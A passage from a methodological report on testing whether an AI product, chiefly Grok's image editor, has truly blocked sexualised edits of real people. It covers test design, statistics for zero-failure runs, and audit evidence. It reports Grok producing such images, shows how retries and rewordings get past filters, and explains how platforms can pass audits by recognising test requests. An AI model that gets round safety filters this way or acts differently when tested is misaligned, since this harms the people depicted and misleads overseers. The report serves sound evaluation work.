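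The test needs separate cells for each language. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, asked Microsoft's Copilot 100 questions about the 2024 European and American elections, twice in each of ten languages. Copilot's filter, which replaced answers with a standard message, blocked 93% of the European questions in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American questions, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. An English-only test would have suggested that the filter nearly always worked. Native speakers had checked the translations, so clumsy wording probably doesn't explain gaps that large.

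The same team also changed one term at a time within a question, for example replacing the European election with the American one. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 71.8% of the European versions and 91% of the American ones. In Dutch, the figures were 39% and 74%. This method can show which part of a request triggers a filter. The study compared chatbots, languages and topics, but it did not measure differences between websites and APIs.

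Few testers can cover as much as *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which drew on more than 700,000 replies from 15 models across 12 locations and 13 languages. A small team could test in English and one or two other languages that many of the product's users speak.

To compare men and women, the tester needs pairs of photographs with similar poses, clothing, lighting and backgrounds, and has to request the same edit for both on the same route and day. Several pairs are better than one, because a filter may react to an incidental detail in one picture. The definition of a revealing result also has to suit both sexes. Swimwear is easier to compare than a bare chest, which means something different on a man. Such a test could show whether xAI protected women better than men, which the February tests of Grok did not settle.

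Still images and video also need separate cells, even within one app, because different models may produce them.

The last variation is between new conversations and continued ones, where the model can see earlier messages that may make it more cautious or more compliant. In one of Reuters' tests, a reporter told Grok that the man in the pictures had seen them and was crying, and Grok kept producing sexualised images of him, according to The Independent. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which ran 20-message conversations with ChatGPT, found that one version's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth message and then declined, a change that testing one request at a time would miss.

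A continued conversation is harder to match between routes. The website keeps the earlier messages automatically, but an API may receive only what the tester's software sends, so the software has to resend the whole conversation with each new message. The ChatGPT study used another AI model to play the user, which made the conversations realistic but let each one develop differently. A fixed script makes the routes easier to compare, though some of its later messages may not fit the chatbot's replies.

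### Accounts and positive controls

The tester prepares fresh accounts with the same age, country, subscription and settings, turns off memory, and records any remaining differences. Old accounts may carry past conversations or warnings, but a company may treat new accounts with more suspicion than those of regular users. If the budget allows, a few trials on consenting volunteers' established accounts would show whether this affects the results.

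Before sending a sensitive request, the tester runs a positive control, a harmless request that should succeed if the route and the equipment work. The control should closely resemble the real test. A question about the weather, for example, shows that the chatbot is online, but not that it can open, edit and return a photograph.

Two controls are better than one for an image editor. The first changes the colour of a teapot, and the second changes the colour of a volunteer's coat in the photograph chosen for the real test. If both edits fail, the route is broken or the account can't edit images. If only the teapot edit works, the product may be blocking all edits of people. If both work and the revealing edit fails, the tester has good evidence that the product specifically blocks revealing edits.

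In the hijab test, Claude said it wouldn't remove the hijab, but it couldn't have done so anyway because it has no image editor. A teapot control would have shown this by failing too. Listing Claude beside Gemini as another product that "refused" would wrongly imply that a safeguard stopped the edit.

Automation can create a similar mistake. Lipphardt and colleagues first tried to control the chatbot websites with software, but the sites blocked it, citing protection against overload attacks, so the researchers entered the requests by hand. A script that didn't check for blocked access might have logged 100 missing answers as successful blocks of the harmful feature.

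The team acknowledges that including a set of harmless statements would have strengthened the study. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a website was stricter about sensitive subjects or more cautious about everything.

The tester should repeat the controls during the run, ideally before and after each small group of sensitive requests. An account may reach its daily image limit halfway through, or the company may restrict it after several refusals. If a control fails, the tester sets aside every result since the last successful control, finds the fault and repeats that group.

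### Sending and recording

Once the controls work, the tester sends matched requests to every route at nearly the same time. A research group can automate this at a modest pace, if the company's terms and the law allow it. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 requests in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they reached a provider's limit. A newsroom could put three reporters on a call, one using the phone app, one the website and one the API, and have them press send together. If that isn't possible, the tester can alternate which route goes first, so that no route is always tested later, when the product may have changed.

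Grok's public reply account gets only the teapot control, because it would post any sensitive result on X.

Testers should send the same request more than once. If a block fails one time in ten, two attempts at the same request will give different results 18% of the time. The smaller the failure rate testers want to detect, the more repeats they need.

The tester logs every attempt, even those that seem to have gone wrong. Each entry includes the time and time zone, route, account, country, app version and model name if shown, along with the exact request and a label for the photograph. It also includes the complete response, any error codes, and how long the response took. A screen recording is useful for phone apps, where an error message may vanish after a few seconds.

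A tester can repeat a failed attempt, but keeps the first result and logs the second attempt separately, because a missing answer may be caused by the block being tested. Klem and Peters reran missing or incomplete answers where they could, which made sense because they were studying what the chatbots said rather than testing a block.

### Labelling the results

The people who label the results shouldn't know which route each one came from. Someone who expects the API to be lax may count a borderline picture from it as a failure but excuse the same picture from the website. In the ChatGPT study, research assistants pasted messages into the website and graded the replies as they arrived, so they knew which route they were grading. When Klem and Peters checked their automated scores, they avoided this by hiding the chatbot and the route from two human annotators.

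To hide the route from the labellers in an image test, a colleague removes screen borders, logos and file names, converts all the pictures to one size and format, and shuffles them. The labellers still see the request and the original photograph, because they need them to judge whether the product did what the tester asked and whether the picture shows the right person.

The labels themselves must describe the result without guessing its cause. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a study of refusals by language models, offers a useful starting point. It grades how much of a request the answer provides, from none, through a safer alternative or part of the content, to essentially all of it. An image test can adapt that scale as follows:

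| Label | What the labeller sees | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | The volunteer, with the change the tester asked for | The block failed |
| Partly complied | The volunteer, with some of that change, or with the change in part of a video | Report separately; the block failed if the result meets the definition set in advance |
| Refused | A message declining the request, or a harmless substitute such as the volunteer in a raincoat | The block worked on this attempt |
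| Silent error | No reply, endless loading, or an error that gives no reason | Unknown |
| Different person shown | The requested content, but with somebody else in it | Report separately; a promise about real people may still hold |

Two people label each result independently, then discuss their disagreements or take them to a third person. The report gives the rate of agreement before that discussion. In the ChatGPT study, the correlation between two graders' scores for individual behaviours was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pictures of clothing should be easier to judge than flattery, but low agreement would still suggest that the definitions need revising.

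Software can sort the results, but it can also misclassify them. A program that searches for apologetic words may label an answer a refusal even though the picture appears below the apology. A program that checks only the first frame of a video may miss a later change. Lipphardt and colleagues also tried to use Gemini as a judge, but its API blocked every request on safety grounds. A badly written script could have recorded those refusals as coming from the product under test.

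The way a test counts silent errors can change its result substantially. Of the 98 requests Reuters sent, 24 produced no sexualized image, but only seven of those were explicitly refused. If all 24 count as successful blocks, the failure rate is 76%. If only the seven refusals count and the other 17 requests are excluded, it is 91%. The true rate for a working image editor is probably between these, because some of the 17 requests returned pictures of different people, so they weren't simply technical faults.

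Controls can narrow that range. If the coat control succeeds on the same account immediately before and after a sensitive request, and the sensitive request returns an error every time, a safeguard is the most likely explanation. The report can then describe the request as "probably blocked" while keeping the silent-error label. If the coat control returns the same error, the tester has learned nothing about the block and marks the cell as untested.

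## How many trials are needed, and what zero failures shows

Suppose a tester sends 60 sensitive requests through the Grok app, every control works, and the app blocks all 60. The tester can't conclude that the feature is disabled, because the 61st request might succeed. But if just one of the 60 had produced an undressed picture of a volunteer, that would have disproved the claim that nobody could do this.

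*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of testing an "existence proof". One failure proves that the product can fail, but it doesn't show how often. Blocked requests can't prove that the product never fails, but they limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be.

### The limit after a clean run

Call the failure rate *p*. The chance that the product blocks one request is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it blocks *n* independent requests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

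(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the failure rate were 4.9%, 60 independent trials would have a 5% chance of showing no failures. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so 4.9% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The 95% means that a tester who used this method repeatedly would set the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n* when that limit is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. None of the published series in the article included a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but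 the upper limit on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

| Trials, all blocked | Exact upper limit | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass a 520-prompt test with no failures 59% of the time.

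The usual "plus or minus" margin of error doesn't work when a test finds no failures. It shrinks to zero, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, which would imply that five blocked requests are enough to be certain the feature is disabled.

A company's published "0%" means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that if the rounding rule is missing too, the figure doesn't even show that there were no failures. For example, xAI reported a violation rate of 0.00 for Grok 4.20 in chat, which could be four failures in 1,000, rounded down.

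### A test with 24 cells

Grok's inventory has seven routes, but the tester sends only harmless requests to the public reply account, which leaves six. With two account types and two regions for each route, there are 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 test cells.

The tester needs 59 trials without a failure to bring the limit for one cell below 5%. Each limit has its own chance of being wrong, so testing 24 cells makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong. If every cell really failed 5% of the time, there would be a 68% chance that at least one of them had no failures in 60 trials.

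The usual solution is to divide the permitted 5% risk of error among the cells. The chance that at least one limit is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so each cell gets 0.05/24, or about 0.2%. The number of clean trials per cell must then satisfy:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05/24, which gives *n* ≥ 120.4

Testing all 24 cells takes 121 trials per cell, or 2,904 in total. If none shows a failure, the tester can say with joint 95% confidence that no cell has a failure rate above 5%.

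A tester who wants to state only that every cell is below 5% can use fewer trials. If the tester decides beforehand to make that statement only if all 24 cells have zero failures, 59 trials per cell are enough, or 1,416 in all. A cell that was really above 5% would have less than a 5% chance of passing, and the statement requires every cell to pass. But one failure anywhere rules out the statement and leaves the tester with no joint guarantee for the other 23 cells. The larger test is better for a report that gives results route by route.

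Many newsrooms would lack the resources for either. If they ran ten trials per cell, 240 in all, and saw no failures, the joint upper limit on the failure rate in each cell would be 46%, which rules out only a block that fails about half the time or more.

Pooling the cells can hide a failure in one of them. Across all cells, 2,904 trials with no failures give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, but that limit applies only to the average across the cells. Suppose the feature still worked for 60 of the 2,904 requests, all in the same cell, such as paying subscribers on the website in Britain. The pooled failure rate would be 2.1%, and the company could accurately say that it had blocked 98% of requests, even though half of the requests in that cell had worked.

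Pooled results can also be misleading when they show no failures. Five trials in each of 24 cells make 120 trials, and if none fails, the upper limit on the pooled failure rate is 2.5%. But a cell with a 30% failure rate would pass all five of its trials about one time in six.

Comparing the routes with each other also requires a correction, because six routes make 15 pairs and one pair may well look different by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison made, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out.

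### Trials that come in groups

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. But a tester might fill a cell with about ten requests for each of 12 volunteers' photographs. If a filter reacts to something in one photograph, it may block all ten requests for the same reason, so the last nine would add little information.

Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of trials in a group and *ρ* measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 121 trials give only about as much information as 64 independent ones. To make up for this, the tester would need about 230 trials per cell, or 5,520 in all. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation, but the effect of grouping can be large. On a reading test with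 several questions about each passage, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the uncertainty was three times as large as a formula that ignores grouping would give.

Testing more photographs is usually better than repeating the same request more times, but some repeats are still necessary. Broadwater (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that models with similar scores on a conventional, shallow test could have substantially different failure rates when given the same prompts many times.

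Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred requests in one long conversation, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a new conversation and preferably a new tester.

### The Reuters counts

The rule of three doesn't easily extend to tests in which some requests get through, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. For those tests, the tester can use a Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples. It gives a range of plausible failure rates that always stays between 0% and 100%.

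In Reuters' first batch, 45 of 55 requests succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 90% for the success rate. In the second, 29 of 43 succeeded, which gives roughly 53% to 80%. The whole second range is above half, so if the requests were reasonably typical and independent, Grok was still complying with most such requests in late January.

It is much less certain whether Grok had improved. If its failure rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear by chance about 10% of the time (a p-value of 0.10). Fisher's exact test, which Bowyer and colleagues consider overly cautious for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.15. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 31 percentage points to a rise of 3. A Bayesian calculation using no prior information about either rate gives a probability of about 95% that the failure rate fell.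 The results favour an improvement but don't establish one by the usual 5% standard. Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 82% to 67%.

The requests also came from only nine reporters, each of whom probably had a habitual way of writing them. If all nine contributed equally to both batches and *ρ* was 0.2, the 55 requests carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the 43 as much as about 24. The p-value then rises to about 0.23. That *ρ* is only an illustration, and the real one can't be estimated from the published totals. More elaborate corrections would be unreliable with nine reporters, since *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum.

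Some requests were linked even more closely. The Independent describes a London reporter who asked for a picture of a colleague in a bikini, then asked for a more outrageous pose. Grok had already complied once, which may have made it more likely to comply again. The published totals don't show whether Reuters counted such follow-ups separately.

The second batch can't have been an exact repeat of the first, because it had 12 fewer requests. If it contained more of the scenarios that Grok tended to refuse, the rate would have fallen even if Grok hadn't changed. The best remedy would have been to send the same requests with the same photographs both times and compare each pair of results. Miller shows that pairing removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. If two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of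 the difference without adding any questions.

### What a small failure rate means in use

Even a 1% failure rate matters, because a user can try again. If each try is independent, the chance of reaching the feature at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 tries. At a failure rate of 4.9%, the upper limit after 60 trials with no failures, it reaches 50% after 14 tries.

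The 63% figure also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose one photograph in 100 always gets past the block and the other 99 never do. The average failure rate is still 1%, but retrying doesn't help someone who is targeting a particular person. The block gives no protection to the one person in 100 whose photograph gets past it. A user who learns from each refusal and rewords the request may have a better than 63% chance of succeeding.

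Retrying can be effective against real models, and in one comparison it seems to have worked nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness setting turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and some of the prompts weren't very harmful.

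The same paper examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score counted a prompt as successful if the best of 392 responses was judged harmful, while the second allowed only one response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Testers should therefore report the failure rate for a single try separately from the rate over several tries. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of tries beforehand, so nobody can pick the most striking result afterwards.

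Many users making a few requests each can get past a block that rarely fails, just as one persistent user can. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), Grok was producing about 190 sexualized images a minute before the restrictions. If users made the same number of requests and the block failed 1% of the time, nearly two a minute would still succeed, or about 2,700 a day. The lower estimate from Conger and colleagues, 1.8 million images in nine days, gives 2,000 a day. Demand would probably fall once most requests failed, although some users would retry.

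### When labellers make mistakes

A clean run is only as reliable as the people or software labelling it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship between the true failure rate *p* and the rate that a tester should expect to observe:

observed rate = (share of true failures caught) × *p* + (share of harmless results wrongly flagged) × (1 − *p*)

If labellers never flag a harmless result but miss a tenth of true failures, the observed failure rate is 0.9*p*, where *p* is the true rate. The upper limit on *p* after 60 clean trials then rises from 4.9% to 4.9%/0.9, or about 5.4%. To keep it below 5%, the tester needs 66 clean trials instead of 59.

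The tester can estimate how many failures the labellers miss by mixing in known examples, such as photographs of consenting volunteers in swimwear. That estimate is also uncertain. If the labellers miss 5 of 50 examples, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 21%, which would raise the limit to 6.2%.

False alarms matter more when the tester is looking for a single harmful result. If labellers wrongly flag 2% of harmless results, a perfect block will appear to fail six times in 300 trials on average. The two labellers should therefore recheck every apparent failure before the tester publishes it, which takes little time if the product blocks nearly everything.

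Labellers may also be more accurate on one route than on another, or make different kinds of mistake on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and an automated judge labels about 80% of the results from each correctly. Its labels still give failure rates of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because its mistakes differ between the two. Testers should therefore measure missed failures and false alarms separately for every route.

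### How low a rate counts as "disabled"

The argument for zero tolerance is that if a company says nobody can use a feature and someone then uses it, the statement is false. Blocking 999 requests out of 1,000 doesn't help the person whose picture came from the remaining one. A company that can't make its block reliable could instead stop its product from editing photographs of people altogether. That would remove many harmless uses, but it would bring the company much closer to being able to say truthfully that it had removed the feature.

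The main objection to a zero-failure rule is that no finite test can show a failure rate of zero, so the verdict depends partly on the tester's budget. A product that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 94% chance of passing a 60-trial test but only a 5% chance of passing one with 3,000 trials, so a company would do better with a less thorough auditor. The company would also get no credit for reducing a failure rate from 82% to 0.1%, even though that would spare a great many people.

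A stated threshold avoids those problems if the tester sets it before seeing the results, but it can still be far too generous. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of how to test AI evaluation systems, set a tolerance of 20% in advance. It recorded no false alarms among 20 components, which gave an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, and so counted safety as confirmed. The authors noted that this didn't mean the evaluator never raised false alarms. But if a tester used the same tolerance for an undressing feature, a block that might fail on one request in seven would pass.

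Kaur proposes setting the standard of evidence according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers clearing an unsafe product 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and thinks the product's failure rate is equally likely to be 1%, which would be unacceptable, or 0.5%, which would be acceptable. The evidence then has to favour the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 915 trials with no failures. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% by the same standard takes 9,204. The method makes the regulator's priorities explicit, but someone still has to decide which rate is acceptable and how much worse one mistake is than the other.

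Kaur's calculations also show that blocked requests still count as evidence after a failure. One failure in 520 trials is nearly seven times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which would produce about five failures on average. The same test can therefore disprove a company's claim that the feature never works and support a claim that it rarely does.

The standard should depend on what the company said. If it said that no user could do something, as X did about revealing edits by the Grok account, one confirmed failure in ordinary use is enough to show that the statement is false. The report should still give the failure rate, because one failure in two requests is a very different problem from one in 1,000. If the company claimed only to have reduced the harm, the tester can compare the upper limit on the failure rate with a threshold set in advance.

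That threshold should account for how many people are likely to try. At 200,000 attempts a day, roughly the scale Conger and colleagues estimate, even a 0.1% failure rate would produce 200 pictures a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures in one cell, or about 72,000 across all 24, even without the correction for joint confidence. Few outside testers could run that many, so a company that claims such a low rate should have to supply evidence for it.

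## Judging the company's own evidence and testing again over time

A company that says its block fails less than once in 1,000 requests can support the claim with internal evidence, such as settings and logs. It can also use this evidence to answer questions that outside testers can't, no matter how many requests they send.

An outside test rarely shows why a request failed. When the Grok app returns an error, a filter may have stopped the edit, or the image server may have been overloaded and the same request could succeed an hour later. A tester with a few accounts also can't tell whether the block covers every user. The company may have switched it on for only nine accounts in ten, and Wang and colleagues could not rule out hidden experiments of this kind. Each result describes only one moment and doesn't show whether the company retrained the model or just changed a setting that an employee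 could change back.

### Five kinds of inside evidence

A list of the settings for each route shows where the company has turned the block on, for which accounts and in which countries. It is the quickest way to find a route the company forgot. But it shows the settings only at the moment of export, and a setting's name doesn't prove what the setting does. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that Meta's AI agent Muse blocked web addresses including nytimes.com, bbc.com and apnews.com under the label "safety blocklist". To check what a setting does, the auditor can ask an engineer to turn it off and on for one test account, and request the same edit of a consenting volunteer's photograph each time. If the result doesn't change, either another layer is blocking the edit or the setting has no effect.

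Release records show when the company made a change, which app versions include it and what share of accounts received it. They might have explained why Grok complied with fewer of Reuters' requests in late January than in the middle of the month. But what the company released may differ from what people are using. Some phones still have the old app, and engineers may have reversed the change after it caused faults. The tester can compare the records with dated test results. If the records show that the block reached every account on Tuesday, but the edit still works in an up-to-date app on Thursday, either the records are wrong or the block doesn't work.

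Logs of blocked and completed requests can cover everyone, including people who make pictures privately and never post them. But the company usually uses its own filter to classify requests as harmful. If the filter misses a harmful edit, the log records it as an ordinary completed request, so the log may show no failures even when harmful edits got through.

Testers can estimate how many harmful pictures a company's log misses. Suppose they have made 20 revealing pictures of consenting volunteers. The company hands over its log for that period before learning which accounts were the testers', and the log marks 12 of the 20 as harmful. The log catches about 60%, so if it shows 300 harmful pictures a day, the true number is probably nearer 500. With only 20 examples, anything from about 380 to 780 is plausible, and the estimate assumes that the testers' requests resemble other people's.

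Published totals are harder to check. Large platforms report their moderation decisions in the EU to a public database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) collected 1.58 billion of these records from eight platforms over eight months to look for incomplete, vague or implausible reporting. TikTok had filed 646 million of them, while X had filed 628,000. The totals alone can't show whether X had less to remove, removed less of it or reported less of what it removed.

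Code review can show how a block works and which routes pass through it, but only for the code the company provides. X has published much of the code that chooses posts for users' timelines, about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They found 13 dead ends, where running code depended on a model, service, list or value that X had not released. For example, the code includes a filter that removes posts Grok has labelled as adult content. The filter is off by default, and X did not publish the setting it uses in practice, so a reader cannot tell whether X has turned it on.

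Published code may also include safeguards no longer in use. X's release contains training code for an abuse classifier, but none of the released systems call it. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in older code that the current timeline no longer reaches. These would have looked like further dead ends if the researchers hadn't checked whether the code still ran.

Even a complete release of the code wouldn't prove that the same code runs on the company's servers. An auditor can check this by using the code to predict how the product should respond to particular requests, then sending those requests from an ordinary account.

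Interviews with staff can reveal why the company chose its fix, who can reverse it and which routes worried the engineers. Interviewees may repeat the official account, though, especially if the company chose them or a manager is in the room. The auditor can ask several engineers separately to list every route to the image model, compare their lists with the route inventory, and test any route missing from the inventory.

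*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. An auditor who has seen settings and logs should therefore state which conclusions depend on the company's honesty.

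Hiring an outside firm doesn't solve this problem if the firm mainly reads documents. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four independent audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. It focuses on duties that auditors can't verify from documents alone, such as the ban on using sensitive personal data to target ads.

### When the platform supplies the data

Researchers who study platforms often collect posts through a research API, which the platform builds and controls. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one test account on Instagram before the 2024 American election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election. They saved every post the platforms recommended, more than 4,000 in all, then looked for the same posts through the research APIs. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

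Much of the Instagram gap came from a rule that limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered that threshold to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the Instagram posts, so the 50% figure is probably out of date.

Deleted posts are a more lasting problem. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts were unavailable when the researchers checked again over the following weeks. At the last check, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. The study didn't measure sexual images, but the gap there could well be larger, because the most abusive pictures are what a platform should remove first. Removal helps the people in the pictures, but researchers who collect data later will see fewer abusive posts than users did. Meta's research library also leaves out age-restricted posts.

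Errors and changes by the platform can also undermine a study. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases involving Meta. In Social Science One, a data-sharing programme, Meta gave scientists data that turned out to contain inconsistencies. A later study of political polarisation drew criticism because Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research. Neither case, as described in the paper, proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

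*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on the platform's audit channel may be unable to detect deliberate deception. "Fairwashing" means making a system look fair only to its auditors. The platform can put a fair model on the audit channel and a different one in its product. As long as the audit answers pass the test and are consistent with each other, the auditor can't detect the substitution from them.

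An auditor can detect a misleading audit channel by comparing some of its answers with a second source, such as the ordinary app. In one simulation, an audit channel hid a strong gender bias in a model that predicted people's incomes. With a budget of 750 queries, using 127 for the comparison exposed the deception 70% of the time, and using about 340 exposed it practically every time. The simulation did not test a real platform, and the method works only if the platform doesn't also recognise the auditor in the app.

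The two sources don't have to match perfectly, but the auditor needs to know how often they would disagree if the platform were honest. That figure must not come from the platform, which could overstate it to hide deception. For an image editor, the tester can roughly estimate it by sending harmless edits through both routes.

### Tuning to the test

Tuning to the test means changing a product so it passes known test requests while the underlying harm remains possible. Internal Meta documents, described in a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), show that the company came close to doing this while also doing some good.

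In 2024, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging its work against scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Staff found no such advertisements in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries.

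Meta also changed the library so that each new search made Meta's systems recheck the displayed advertisements. A regulator's searches for scams therefore helped clean up the results used to judge the company.

Meta said this was not misleading because it had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. It also reported that user complaints about scams had halved in a year. The deletions were real and probably protected some people. But once Meta was removing scam advertisements from the results of the regulators' own searches, those results could no longer show how common scams were on the rest of the platform.

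A company could do something similar with an image editor by blocking the exact photographs and wordings in a published test, or by applying stricter filters to accounts that it associates with journalists. It might not intend to deceive anyone, since engineers who receive 50 examples of failures will naturally work until those 50 are fixed.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove in a 2025 paper that if a platform knows what the auditor knows, the auditor can't prevent it from passing with answers that differ from what other users get. An auditor accepts a set of answers if they meet the standard and look plausible. At least one set must satisfy both conditions, or no platform could ever pass. A platform that knows both conditions can give the auditor such a set, whatever its product does for everyone else. The proof assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform can recognise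 every test request, so the practical lesson is to make test requests hard to recognise.

### Scoring requests by meaning

Regulators can't always keep a test secret, because they often have to publish the standard that companies must meet. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (May 2026) ask when a published safety score can still prove that harm is low if the company is trying to game the score.

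In the model, a platform recommends posts. A regulator publishes a list of posts, including different versions of the same post, and scores each version from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks to an automated detector. The regulator also limits the average score of everything the platform shows. The platform can then choose whichever versions suit it best, such as a paraphrase or a version with a different caption or thumbnail. It can't invent versions outside the published list or change the regulator's scores.

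The system fails if the regulator scores each version separately, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose a detector scores two versions of a harmful post at 0.85 and 0.10. The platform can show everyone the second version, which lowers the platform's average score without reducing the harm.

To repair this, the regulator groups versions that mean the same thing and gives the whole group the highest score that any of its versions received, so switching between them no longer changes the score. Burnat and Davidson call this the "semantic envelope". They prove that it raises scores the least of all repairs that give each group a single score and never lower any version's original score.

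Their main example has four harmless posts and three harmful ones, with two versions of each harmful post. With a limit of 0.10 and separate scores, a platform that maximises its own benefit shows only harmful posts and still passes. With grouped scores, the same limit forces it to show only harmless ones. At a looser limit of 0.20, harmful posts make up 100% of what it shows with separate scores and 7.4% with grouped scores.

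The paper also gives a certificate, an upper limit on harm that holds whatever the platform chooses to show:

harmful share ≤ *M*/*α* + *η*

Here *M* is the average grouped score of everything shown. The coverage, *α*, is the lowest score of any harmful group, and *η* allows for wrong labels. If every harmful group scores at least 0.90 and the average is 0.20, harmful posts can make up at most 0.20/0.90, or 22%, of what people see. If each version's label has up to an 18% chance of being wrong, the limit on the expected share rises to about 40%.

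The certificate's usefulness depends on the detector's coverage. If the detector gives every version in one harmful group a score of 0.05 or less, the formula puts the limit at 400% or more, which is meaningless. The regulator then has to improve the detector or report that group as uncertified.

Honest labelling matters just as much. The platform can concentrate on the few versions with wrong labels, so a low average error rate isn't enough. Burnat and Davidson therefore want at least three people to judge every version. For a group of 20 versions, that takes about an hour of work at one judgment a minute, and longer if people disagree. Mistakes in grouping cause a similar problem. If the regulator links many near-paraphrases in a chain, the first and last may not mean the same thing.

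All the scores in the paper are invented, even in an example that uses real test sentences about hate speech. Nobody has yet tried the method on a working platform, and the certificate doesn't apply directly to Grok's editor, where users choose the requests.

Grouping requests by meaning is still useful when testing an undressing feature. Suppose a tester tries 20 kinds of edit, each in five wordings, and the company has blocked four wordings of each but missed the fifth. If the tester counts each request separately, the block fails on 20 of 100 requests, or 20%. If the tester counts a kind of edit as a failure whenever any of its wordings works, the failure rate is 100%, because a user willing to try five wordings could get every kind of edit.

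Group rates can also exaggerate a problem. If each wording gets through 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one in a group of five will get through 4.9% of the time, even though no single wording is especially likely to. The tester should report the rate per wording, the rate per group and the number of wordings in each group.

### Making a test harder to recognise

The simplest protection is to keep the requests unpublished. The tester can publish the categories and results, and leave a sealed copy of all the requests with a university or lawyer so that nobody can accuse the tester of changing them later. However, readers then have to trust the tester more, and other researchers can't repeat the test exactly.

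The company can also fairly complain that it can't fix what it isn't shown. While the tester keeps secret a request that still works, other people may be using it to make pictures of real victims. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. For an undressing test, the tester should go further and show the company enough examples to work on a fix.

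A tester can share test requests with the company and still have undisclosed ones for the next test. Suppose the tester writes 120 requests, divides them at random into two halves, and gives the company one half with the results. After the company announces a fix, the tester sends all 120 again. If none of the 60 disclosed requests succeeds but six of the withheld ones do, the fix probably works better on the disclosed examples than on the underlying problem. If it worked equally well on both halves, all six would be in the withheld half only about 1.4% of the time. The tester then discloses those six as well and writes new requests for the next round.

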